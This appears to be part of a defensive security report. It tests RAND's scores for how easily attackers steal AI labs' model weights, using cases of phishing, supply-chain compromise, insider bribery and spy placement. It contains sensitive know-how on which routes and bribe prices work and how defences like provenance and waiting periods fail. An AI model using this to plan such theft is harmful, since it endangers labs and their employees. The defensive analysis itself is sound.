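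An attacker can also choose recipients more carefully. If they write only to ten people whose accounts are all useful, the chance of at least one success is the same 18 percent at a 2 percent success rate per person, but 65 percent if good research raises that rate to 10 percent. The syndicates and states in the higher tiers have the time for this. They are also better at using an ordinary account to reach a more powerful one. RAND scores amateurs 2 and syndicates 5 on that ability.

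Labs can't expect to prevent every stolen login. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute where several of the field trial's researchers work, reports that they recommend assuming personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts and preparing to contain the intruders.

### Teenagers and a foreign intelligence service

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, found in its 2023 review of Lapsus$ that the group had broken into some very well-defended companies with cheap, well-known methods. Members called help desks, took over employees' phone numbers, bought stolen credentials and sent login prompts until a tired employee approved one. They also paid some employees for access. At Microsoft, a single compromised account let them take some source code.

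Lapsus$ is hard to place in one tier. Several people worked together for months, which is more than OC2 allows, but they fell far short of OC3's ten experienced professionals and $1 million. One teenage member's attack on Rockstar Games in 2022 is easier to classify. The BBC reported from his trial that he carried it out from a hotel room while on bail, using a phone and the room's television. He had more skill than an amateur but only an amateur's resources, so the attack fits OC2 and makes that tier's score of 4 for social engineering believable. The Board also reports that companies with stronger multifactor authentication and quick detection of suspicious account activity resisted the group especially well.

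Microsoft disclosed a different kind of intrusion in January 2024. The attackers belonged to a group that the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Starting in late November 2023, they tried common passwords on a number of accounts until they got into an old test account without multifactor authentication. They used it to get into the company's email system, where they read the messages of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January, about seven weeks after it began.

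This was probably an OC4 operation, since such a service can run many of them a year. The attackers got in by guessing passwords. That method has its own row in the matrix, so the attack doesn't directly test the score for social engineering, but it does show that a capable state will use a very cheap method if the target leaves one open. The attackers needed only one forgotten account, and getting in through it would have counted as a success in RAND's sense. In March 2024 Microsoft said the attackers were using information from the stolen emails to get into source code repositories and internal systems.

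### Attempts on AI companies

Attackers have already targeted AI labs' employees. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that a group it suspected of being based in China had emailed its staff while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. The attachments contained spyware, but OpenAI said its filters stopped the messages before they reached employees' work inboxes. In May 2024, the security company Proofpoint had described a campaign by the same group against fewer than ten people, all of whom seemed to have links to one leading American AI organisation. With so few targets, a 2 percent success rate per message would give the attackers less than a one in five chance of at least one success, and the filters reduced that chance further.

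Exposed credentials may be the more common weakness at AI companies. RAND cites an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, contain a password, key or similar secret. In 2025 the security company Wiz searched GitHub for secrets belonging to 50 leading AI companies and found working secrets for 65 percent of the companies, although most of the 50 were not frontier labs. The same year, the news site KrebsOnSecurity reported that an xAI employee had published a key to the company's private models. The key still worked about two months after a security firm warned the employee.

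The xAI key let its finder query unreleased models. As far as outsiders know, it didn't give access to the model weights, so it wouldn't have counted as a success, except perhaps for someone trying to reconstruct a model from its answers. Exposed credentials are common enough to justify the amateur's score of 3 if a fair share of them give useful access, but the published cases don't show how large that share is.

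### What hardware keys change

A hardware security key is a small device that proves the user's identity to a website. It responds only if the site's address is genuine, so a fake login page gets nothing it can use. Google reported in 2019 that codes sent by text message stopped 96 percent of bulk phishing attacks and 76 percent of targeted ones, while security keys stopped all attacks of both types.

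A phishing campaign in 2022 tested hardware keys against real attackers. According to the internet company Cloudflare, at least 76 of its employees received text messages that led to a fake login page, and three entered their passwords. The attackers still couldn't log in, because every employee had a hardware key. The same campaign breached Twilio, a communications company without that protection. Rozema and Davis cite 9,931 compromised accounts at more than 130 organisations in attacks attributed to the criminals behind the campaign.

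Keys are much less help against the other ways in:

| Way in | Basic multifactor authentication | Hardware keys |
|---|---|---|
| Fake login page | Blocks some attacks | Block nearly all |
| Call to the help desk | Little help if staff will reset it | Little help if staff will replace the key |
| Stolen login session | Little help | Little help |
| Exposed password | Blocks most attacks | Block nearly all, if every account requires a key |
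| Exposed key for software | No help | No help |

A company that gives everyone a hardware key but lets the help desk replace one after a friendly phone call has mostly moved the weakness from the login to the help desk. Mandiant's cases showed that attackers already use the phone a great deal. A second factor also protects only the accounts where it is switched on, and nobody had switched one on for the Microsoft account that attackers broke into.

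RAND assumes a victim without hardware keys, which first appear at SL2 as an example of how to protect sensitive actions. If a lab requires keys on every account, the amateur's score for social engineering should probably fall from 3 to 2, and to 1 if the help desk also strictly verifies callers' identities. A syndicate has months to find an employee whose session it can steal or a support worker it can persuade, so its score might fall only from 5 to 4.

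## Testing the scores for supply-chain compromise

Hardware keys protect a lab's logins, but an attacker can also get in through something the lab takes from outsiders. An engineer who installs a free code library is trusting everyone who can publish a new version of it. RAND gives amateurs a 1 on all four routes of this kind, although people have slipped malicious code into popular packages at almost no cost. The score is defensible only because it describes an attack on one chosen company.

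### Four routes that are easy to confuse

News reports tend to call all four routes supply-chain attacks, but they give the attacker different things and demand different resources.

| Route | What the attacker goes after | What it gives the attacker | What it takes | RAND's scores, OC1 to OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside code built into the codebase | A free library or development tool | Code running on developers' machines, in automated builds or in the lab's products | A stolen publishing account, or the trust of a volunteer project | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 |
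| Compromise of the ML supply chain | ML libraries, shared notebooks, downloaded models, labelled data, AI chips | Code running on researchers' machines, sometimes close to the weights | Much the same, plus some knowledge of machine learning | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 |
| Services and equipment | Computers, network software, chat and login services | Anything from one office device to most of the network | A break-in at the supplier or, for hardware, a presence in the factory or delivery chain | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 |
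| Vendors with access to information | The vendor's own systems | Whatever data or access the vendor holds | A break-in at the vendor | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 |

RAND thinks attackers may need less skill with software flaws to compromise ML tools than to compromise ordinary code, because developers build these tools quickly and security suffers. Model files can also carry an attack, since some older formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the model. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. A frontier lab trains its own main models, so malicious model files matter mostly when its researchers download other people's models to test them.

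### Two patient attacks and three cheap ones

SolarWinds, an American company, sells software for managing corporate networks. In 2020, attackers whom the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in its official updates. The White House said in February 2021 that about 18,000 organisations had downloaded a tampered update, and that the attackers had then compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

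Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, estimated that more than 1,000 engineers had worked on the attack, which would make it an OC5 operation. But Microsoft was one of the victims, and victims have some reason to make their attackers look formidable, so OC4 seems at least as likely.

XZ Utils is a free compression tool that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in 2021, helped its overworked volunteer maintainer for over two years and gained the right to publish releases. In February 2024 this person released a version with a backdoor that worked through SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. About five weeks later a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, found the backdoor while investigating why logins were taking half a second too long. By then, few systems had installed the release except those running test versions of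 Linux.

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, though many researchers suspect a state because of the patience involved. If one person worked on it half-time throughout, the attack may have taken little more than one person-year of labour, and an OC3 operation has about three. A criminal gang could probably have done the work but might not have been willing to wait two years for a payoff.

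The attack on PyTorch, one of the main libraries for training AI models, took far fewer resources. In December 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, under the same name as a component of PyTorch's nightly test builds. For five days, people who installed those builds on Linux could get the malicious package instead of the real component, and it copied sensitive data from their machines. An amateur would have had the resources for this attack, although spotting the opportunity took some skill.

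In December 2024, attackers exploited a weakness in the automated build process of Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library, to publish versions that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. The attackers had code running on other people's machine-learning systems but apparently sought only a small profit.

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main index of JavaScript packages. Once on a developer's machine, it searched for credentials and used them to publish infected versions of that developer's packages. CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages, of which the attacker had to infect only the first few.

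### The developer tools of 2026

Supply-chain attacks reached a frontier lab in 2026. The first big one hit LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI models from different companies. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions that searched machines for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build process.

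LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital, the technology arm of England's health service, said in an alert that they were removed three hours after the upload. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports 434,000 affected software pipelines, the automated systems that build and test code. The summary was written by an AI, so its exact numbers deserve some caution, but thousands of victims in a few hours is plausible for a library that developers download millions of times a day.

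A week later, attackers hijacked the npm account of a maintainer of Axios, a library that JavaScript programs use to exchange data over the web. Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) discloses that a malicious version of Axios ran in the process OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications. That process had access to the certificate that proves a program comes from OpenAI. The company concluded from the timing of the steps that the attackers probably hadn't obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway.

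In May the hacking group TeamPCP, which researchers also link to the LiteLLM attack, released a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud. *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the group abused the publishing process of TanStack, a set of web development libraries, to spread 84 malicious packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the wider campaign counts more than 170 npm packages and two Python packages, one of them for using models from the French lab Mistral.

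According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware reached two employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI replaced the signing certificates for its products, which were also in those repositories. It found no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials or reached its intellectual property. By RAND's definition, the attack succeeded only if the credentials gave the attackers a way towards the weights, and outsiders can't tell whether they did.

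The table compares the cases. The tiers are estimates, since nobody outside the groups knows what they spent.

| Case | Effort | Access gained | Likely tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | A large team for more than a year | A backdoor at up to 18,000 organisations | OC4 or OC5 |
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | Probably hours or days | Sensitive data from the machines of people using test builds | OC1 or OC2 |
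| XZ Utils, 2024 | Over two years, perhaps part-time | A way into many Linux servers, had it spread | OC4, though OC3 had the labour |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Probably days, with some skill | Code running on users' machines | OC2 |
| npm worm, 2025 | Probably weeks | Developers' credentials and over 500 packages | OC2 or OC3 |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Several linked break-ins | Credentials from thousands of organisations | OC3 |
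| Axios, March 2026 | One hijacked account and a custom backdoor | Code running in OpenAI's signing process, among others | OC3 or OC4 |
| TanStack, May 2026 | A worm and an abused publishing process | Two OpenAI devices and some credentials | OC3 |

Malicious packages ran inside OpenAI twice in about six weeks, though the attackers apparently weren't targeting it specifically. A syndicate that spent months targeting one company should do better, so a 4 for OC3 seems fair.

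The 5 for OC4 is less certain, because the XZ attacker lost over two years of work when one engineer got curious. But an OC4 operation has enough staff to make several attempts at once. If each attempt has a 15 percent chance of success and the outcomes are independent, there is an 80 percent chance that at least one of ten will succeed.

### What vendors hold

Vendors are often easy to break into. An amateur could have carried out the November 2025 attack on Mixpanel, a vendor that analysed how people used OpenAI's website for developers. The attackers got into Mixpanel's systems with a phishing text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025).

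Mixpanel didn't hold anything that led to the weights. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says the affected data included some users' names, email addresses, approximate locations and similar details, but no passwords, keys or conversations. The data could help someone write phishing emails to OpenAI's customers, which is much less of a threat to the weights than phishing the lab's own staff. Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy of the affected data 16 days after discovering the attack, and OpenAI stopped using the company.

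Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to produce training data, held more sensitive material. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed a breach linked to the LiteLLM attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. According to unconfirmed reports, the breach might also have exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

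The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. If the claims are true, the thieves got algorithmic insights rather than weights. They also took an indirect route, probably from a security scanner to a library to a data supplier. Even if a lab inspects its suppliers, it can hardly inspect every tool that those suppliers' own suppliers use.

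Few vendors need the weights, and those that handle them, such as cloud companies, tend to have much better security than Mixpanel. That probably explains why RAND gives syndicates only a 2 on this route.

### Reaching somebody and reaching a chosen lab

Someone who publishes a malicious package to steal cryptocurrency succeeds if anyone with cryptocurrency installs it. A thief who wants one lab's weights needs four things to go right:

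- the lab uses the package
- it installs the malicious version before someone removes it
- the code lands on a machine that leads towards the weights
- the attacker recognises this before the lab replaces its credentials

A large lab that updates packages automatically is quite likely to install a bad version even if it is available only briefly. Suppose an automated job downloads the newest version of a package once a day at a random time. The chance that it does so during a particular 40-minute window is under 3 percent. But if a company has 100 such jobs and they run independently, the chance that at least one does so is 94 percent.

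Using the access is harder. Malware that hits thousands of companies sends back a large number of credentials, and somebody has to work out which ones matter. The SolarWinds attackers followed up at only about 0.6 percent of the organisations that downloaded a tampered update, presumably the ones they wanted most. An intelligence service has the staff to sort through the credentials, but an amateur with several days probably doesn't, and might not recognise a valuable cloud key before it stops working.

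An amateur's odds fall quickly with each step, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting malicious code into a package that the target uses. There is then a 50 percent chance that the target installs it in time, and a 30 percent chance that the code opens a useful way in and the attacker notices. The combined chance is 4.5 percent. A score of 2 would require each of the three chances to be almost 60 percent.

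So a 1 is too low for an amateur who will accept any victim, and the PyTorch case suggests that a 3 would be closer. For a chosen company, the 1 still looks right. The true figure may be near the top of that score's band for the average tech company RAND asked about, where one developer's laptop might give access to nearly everything. It may be much lower for a lab that isolates its weights. The finding by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that amateurs can use this route is about insights, which are often stored on the laptops where a malicious package first lands.

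Criminals can narrow the gap between the two kinds of success by working together. Nolan cites reports that TeamPCP wanted to team up with ransomware and extortion groups to go after affected companies. A group that infects a lab by chance could pass the access to someone who knows how to use it, so the amateur's score understates the danger of untargeted attacks to labs.

Large victim counts can also mislead in the other direction. RAND writes that a 2022 breach of the login provider Okta let Lapsus$ access 366 companies, but that number was Okta's early estimate of how many customers the breach might have affected. Okta's final investigation found that the intruders had accessed two customers.

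### Why hardware stays with states

RAND's row for services and equipment ranges from chat software to building wiring, and one set of scores can't fit all of it. An attacker can compromise an online service with a stolen password. A malicious package is free to copy, and its author can publish it anonymously from anywhere. An altered chip has to be designed, made and delivered to the right building, and it is harder to replace than a package if it doesn't work.

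The best-documented hardware operations needed a state's money or legal powers. In Operation Rubicon, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and read the messages of dozens of countries over several decades. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that they paid $5.75 million in 1970, or almost $50 million in today's money, which is about five times the budget of an OC4 operation. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe a cheaper method: the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to customers and installed surveillance devices. A criminal gang might intercept one parcel, but it would struggle to find the right one and alter its contents without leaving traces.

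Some of the evidence is much weaker. RAND cites allegations that China tampered with server hardware used by top American companies. Bloomberg published the best-known version in 2018, but Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced an altered circuit board.

Malicious hardware can be cheap. RAND notes that a USB cable with a hidden chip costs $180 and can give an attacker full remote control of a device. But the attacker has to get the cable onto an employee's desk, and the matrix has a separate row for planted devices.

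A new matrix should probably split this row. Online services could keep their scores of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5, while something like 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 would suit hardware better. The hardware scores of 3 and 5 are little more than guesses because there are so few public cases. Firmware, the software built into a device, falls somewhere in between because an attacker who breaks into the manufacturer can tamper with updates remotely.

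### Pinned versions and waiting periods

Pinning means specifying the exact version of each package a project uses, ideally with a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, so that the project doesn't install new releases automatically. People who used LiteLLM's official container image escaped the March attack because the image had pinned versions. OpenAI blamed its Axios exposure partly on a build step that used a movable label instead of a fixed version. The step also lacked a minimum age for new packages, a setting that makes a system wait before it installs a new release.

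Waiting works well against attacks that somebody notices quickly. The table also includes a 2018 attack in which malicious code in event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, stole bitcoin.

| Attack | Time before discovery | Would a seven-day wait have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 40 minutes to three hours | Yes |
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | Five days | Yes, narrowly |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | About five weeks | No |
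| event-stream, 2018 | Nearly two months | No |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About nine months | No |

The event-stream attacker wasn't obviously more capable than the others. The code stayed hidden for so long partly because it activated only inside one particular bitcoin wallet. An attacker targeting a specific lab could do the same, so a waiting period is weaker against targeted attacks than the cases from 2026 suggest. A waiting period also depends on others, such as security companies that scan new packages, finding the problem in the meantime.

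Pinning and waiting also delay security patches, and slow patching makes old flaws so useful to amateurs. A lab therefore needs a quick way to approve urgent fixes, but an attacker may try to disguise a malicious release as one. The defences also have to cover every device. OpenAI had sped up its rollout after the Axios incident, but the two devices the worm reached in May hadn't yet received the new settings.

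### Reproducible builds and provenance records

With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets a bit-for-bit identical file. If an independent party's copy differs from the published one, somebody has probably tampered with the build. This check is well suited to catching attacks like the one on SolarWinds, where the malicious code entered during the build. To run it, however, someone outside the compromised build system would have needed access to the company's private source code.

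Reproducible builds don't help if the source is malicious. The XZ attacker hid most of the backdoor in files that looked like test data and included the part that activated it only in the official source download. Everyone who built from that download would have got the same backdoored program. Comparing the download with the project's public code history would have revealed a difference, but such differences are common and usually harmless. Reproducible builds also can't verify a downloaded AI model, because hardly anyone can afford to repeat the training, and a second run would rarely give identical weights.

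A provenance record is a signed statement from the build system that identifies the source code and process used to build a package. It can expose a package that an attacker uploads with a stolen password. The LiteLLM attackers apparently did this in March, when they bypassed the official release process and uploaded directly to PyPI. Provenance records could have protected only users who checked for them and refused any package without one.

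But a valid record proves only where a package came from, so attackers who take over the official process get valid records too. The TanStack malware could create them at Level 3 of SLSA, a widely used standard, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages*.

LiteLLM had the same problem even after its reforms. After March it moved to a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks, and began signing its container images. LiteLLM (2026) disclosed that on 21 October its own pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version. A user who checked only LiteLLM's signature would have had no reason to reject the release.

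A lab can't count on keeping every malicious package out, so the risk depends heavily on what an infected machine can reach. If the machines that install outside code hold no credentials that would help an attacker reach the weights, a syndicate that gets a package in still needs at least one more route to them. The syndicate's score for outside code should then fall from 4 to perhaps 2.

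## Testing the scores for bribery and insider cooperation

A syndicate that has code on a lab's laptop but can't get from there to the weights could pay someone who already has access. RAND gives a syndicate a 4 for bribery and a lone professional a 1. The known prices of bribes suggest that the 1 is about right for a lab's researchers but too low for the poorly paid staff and contractors at an average tech company.

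### Five kinds of insider

| Insider | Why the person helps | RAND's scores, OC1 to OC5 | Who can use this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | Ambition, anger or conviction | No separate row | Nobody has to recruit this person, who counts as an OC3 attacker |
| Paid | Money or favours | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 | Anyone who can find a willing person and afford the price |
| Coerced | Threats to the person or their family | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 | Gangs, and states even more so, because they can jail people |
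| Placed through hiring | Works for the attacker from the start | 1, 1, 1, 3, 5 | Mostly states, which can train people and wait |
| Talkative | Doesn't realise that anything is wrong | No row | Everyone |

One kind of insider cooperation can turn into another. RAND describes recruiters who persuade an employee to copy a single file as a supposedly harmless favour, then threaten to report the employee unless more favours follow. Recruiters can also hide whom they work for. If an employee thinks AI is advancing too fast, a foreign agent can pose as an activist who wants to slow it down.

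Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list drawing information out of talkative employees as a separate route to algorithmic insights. Such employees can't give away the weights in conversation, but they can mention who has access to them or which system stores them, which helps an attacker choose whom to bribe or deceive.

### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft by a frontier lab's employee was committed by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026) says he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips, network hardware and software that Google uses to train and run large models. This know-how was valuable, but the list of stolen secrets doesn't include any model weights.

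Ding was working for himself and for Chinese start-ups. He discussed becoming chief technology officer of one, then founded another and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out part of the conviction in August. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the judge found that the evidence did not prove Ding knew or intended, while taking the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government.

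The trade-secret convictions stand. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient, so he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. In October the United States also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

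A matrix builder should therefore count Ding in OC3, as an insider acting on his own behalf. Some later news stories still say he gave the material to China, so anyone who collects cases from headlines could easily mistake his for a state operation.

Google took 19 months to discover Ding's first upload. According to the 2024 indictment, it noticed a later upload in early December 2023, and Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work. Google discovered the earlier uploads at the end of that month, after learning that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. Prosecutors also said that an intern had used Ding's badge to make it look as if he was in the office while he was in China.

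### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan's case hasn't gone to trial, so most of what follows is allegation. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television's USB port, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the criminal complaint, says the company then put a camera in the room. On 5 October the camera filmed Alfozan, an engineer, looking behind the television. The same day, security staff found a similar recorder in a bag he had left in another room. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

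Prosecutors say one of his devices held 540 recordings, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, puts the total at over 160 hours and says at least one recording was of a meeting with a foreign government. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* adds that investigators found photos of a confidential partnership document on his phone. The Indian Express, citing a court filing, reports that a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

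The charge is much narrower than these claims, covering only the interception of conversations. It carries up to five years in prison. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. One of his lawyers called the allegations "wholly out of character", and the defence describes him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions.

AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) reports that in October prosecutors suggested the engineer wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that a month later they told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. They did say that his computer contained trade-secret material. On 24 November the judge ordered his release on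 a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027.

OpenAI has said it sees no sign that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. Even if every allegation is true, the case is better evidence for the matrix's row on eavesdropping than for its row on bribery. The company also may not have caught him quickly. The recorder had been in place for only about two days, but prosecutors say he had been recording meetings for three weeks.

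### The support agents at Coinbase

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support agents. The agents copied customers' names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances, but had no access to passwords or the keys that control customers' money. The company told regulators that the breach affected 69,461 people. The criminals wanted the data so they could impersonate Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their cryptocurrency.

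Coinbase said its monitoring had caught agents looking up data without a business reason in the preceding months, and that it had fired them. It learned how large the operation was only when the criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Reuters reported in June 2025 that one agent, who worked in India for the contractor TaskUs, had been photographing her work screen with her phone. A lawsuit by customers alleges that the buyers paid $200 per photo.

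This is the clearest public case of criminals bribing many insiders, but the method suits customer records much better than weights. A photo can capture an address or a password, but weights are terabytes of numbers, far too much to photograph. To steal them, a bribed employee would have to copy files or give somebody else access, which leaves more traces than taking photos.

### Workers hired under false names

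North Korea has placed remote IT workers in Western companies on a larger scale than most people would have expected in 2024. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers use stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American companies. She kept the companies' laptops in her home so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. The scheme brought in more than $17 million.

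Most of these workers seem to want the wages, though some also steal data. In June 2025 US prosecutors alleged that one had taken export-controlled data from a California company that develops AI-powered equipment. The security training company KnowBe4 disclosed in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean engineer after four video interviews and a background check. Its security software detected the malware when he started loading it onto his new laptop.

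These cases make the score of 3 for standard state operations believable, at least for an average tech company that hires people it never meets. For the same company, the syndicates' score of 1 looks too low, and a 2 seems fairer. Chapman's part of the scheme needed little more than a house and an internet connection, and ten experienced criminals could probably copy the rest given several months.

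A frontier lab is a harder target, especially if it interviews candidates in person. Amazon's security chief said in December 2025 that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. A large employer can therefore catch many of them, but their success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many got through. A new hire also starts with little access and may need a long time to earn a role near the weights.

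### What a bribe costs

Public figures for bribes come from courts, police and the criminals themselves, and they vary widely. In July 2025, police in São Paulo said that an IT worker at C&M Software, which connects Brazilian banks to the national payment system, had sold criminals his login and further help for 15,000 reais, or about $2,800. The thieves took roughly $100 million. Later that year, hackers told the news site BleepingComputer that they had agreed to pay an employee of CrowdStrike, a security company, $25,000 for access. CrowdStrike confirmed that an employee had shared pictures of his screen but said that nobody had breached its systems.

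States have paid insiders more. In 2022, a jury found the former Twitter employee Ahmad Abouammo guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. Mint reports that prosecutors said he received hundreds of thousands of dollars for private information about users linked to the kingdom's critics.

The highest offer came from criminals. In 2020 a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, offered a Tesla employee $500,000, and then $1 million, to put malware on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and Kriuchkov later pleaded guilty.

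| Bribe | Compared with the OC2 budget ($10,000) | Compared with the OC3 budget ($1 million) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 per photo, support agent (alleged) | Buys 50 photos | Buys 5,000 photos | Accepted |
| About $2,800, Brazilian IT worker | 28% | 0.3% | Accepted |
| $25,000, CrowdStrike employee (hackers' claim) | 2.5 times the budget | 2.5% | Some screenshots |
| Hundreds of thousands, Twitter employee | At least 20 times | At least 20% | Accepted |
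| $1 million, Tesla employee | 100 times | 100% | Refused and reported |

Pay at AI labs is much higher. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. A lone professional's entire budget equals less than three days of the average employee's stock awards, and a syndicate's equals about eight months.

The employee also has to consider the risk of getting caught. Suppose a researcher would lose $3 million in unvested stock and has a 10 percent chance of getting caught. The expected loss is $300,000, before counting prison or a ruined career. For a cleaner who has the same chance of getting caught and would lose a year's pay of $45,000, the expected loss is $4,500. The lone professional might be able to afford to bribe the cleaner, but could not afford to bribe the researcher.

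This reasoning assumes that people weigh money sensibly, and many insiders don't. RAND cites Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade because she objected to American policy in Central America. An employee with a grievance may help an attacker for free, and one with gambling debts may take a bribe that is very small compared with their salary.

### Whether a 1 is too low for a lone professional

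The Brazilian case shows that a bribe a lone professional could easily afford can enable an enormous theft. But a score of 2 means that more than one in five such operations would succeed, and each person who turns down a bribe may report it.

Suppose that 1 percent of the people an attacker approaches have useful access and say yes, 10 percent report the approach, and the rest ignore it. If the first report ends the operation, the attacker's chance of success cannot exceed 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, however many people they contact. If the attacker can stay anonymous and keep going despite the reports, 50 approaches give a 39 percent chance. Whether the score is a 1 or a 2 therefore depends mainly on whether the company reacts to a report.

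RAND asked about an average tech company with only basic security, where employees may have no one to report a bribe offer to. Such companies often outsource their help desk, and a help-desk worker who can reset an engineer's login is much cheaper to bribe than the engineer. A 2 therefore seems more realistic than a 1 for such a company. The 1 is probably right for a lab where contractors can't reset the accounts of people near the weights.

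The syndicates' score of 4 is harder to test. A gang can easily afford to bribe a Brazilian IT worker or a CrowdStrike employee, and it can promise a share of the profits instead of cash. In 2025 a ransomware group offered the BBC reporter Joe Tidy 15 percent, and later 25 percent, of whatever it could extort from the BBC if he let it use his laptop. But Kriuchkov's group offered the whole OC3 budget to one person and got nothing. A 2 or a 3 looks more accurate for a gang that starts with no insider and tries to bribe researchers who already earn millions.

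### What money does not buy

An attacker first has to find the right person. Professional networking sites list thousands of lab employees, but they don't show who has access to the weights, who is in debt or who is angry with their boss. An intelligence service can learn this from intercepted messages or stolen records, while a lone professional mostly has to guess.

The two sides also have no reason to trust each other. The employee can't be sure that the criminals will pay, and the criminals can't be sure that the employee isn't working with the police. In the Tesla case, the employee met Kriuchkov again under FBI supervision. The group that approached Tidy tried to gain his trust by offering a deposit of about $55,000 in bitcoin, but he still said no.

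Even a willing employee may not have access to what the attacker wants. The Indian Express reports that anyone at OpenAI with access to its main code repository could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that the repository contains neither all of its code nor the model weights, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls. If so, a bribed engineer could sell a lot of know-how but would still need another way to get the weights.

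A lab can make bribery much harder by limiting how many people have access and requiring two of them to approve any copying. The table assumes that each person with access has a 0.5 percent chance of being willing to cooperate, independently of the others.

| People with access | At least one is willing | At least two are willing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 96% |
| 200 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 22% | 3% |

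The attacker still has to find the insiders who are willing, so these figures are upper limits. Requiring two people helps a great deal when 50 have access but little when 1,000 do. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

### How labs warn their staff

OpenAI trains its employees to expect approaches from outsiders, according to Mint. In one scenario, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work. Other sessions cover offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafes and agents who use sex or romance. The company tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given their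 employees similar warnings.

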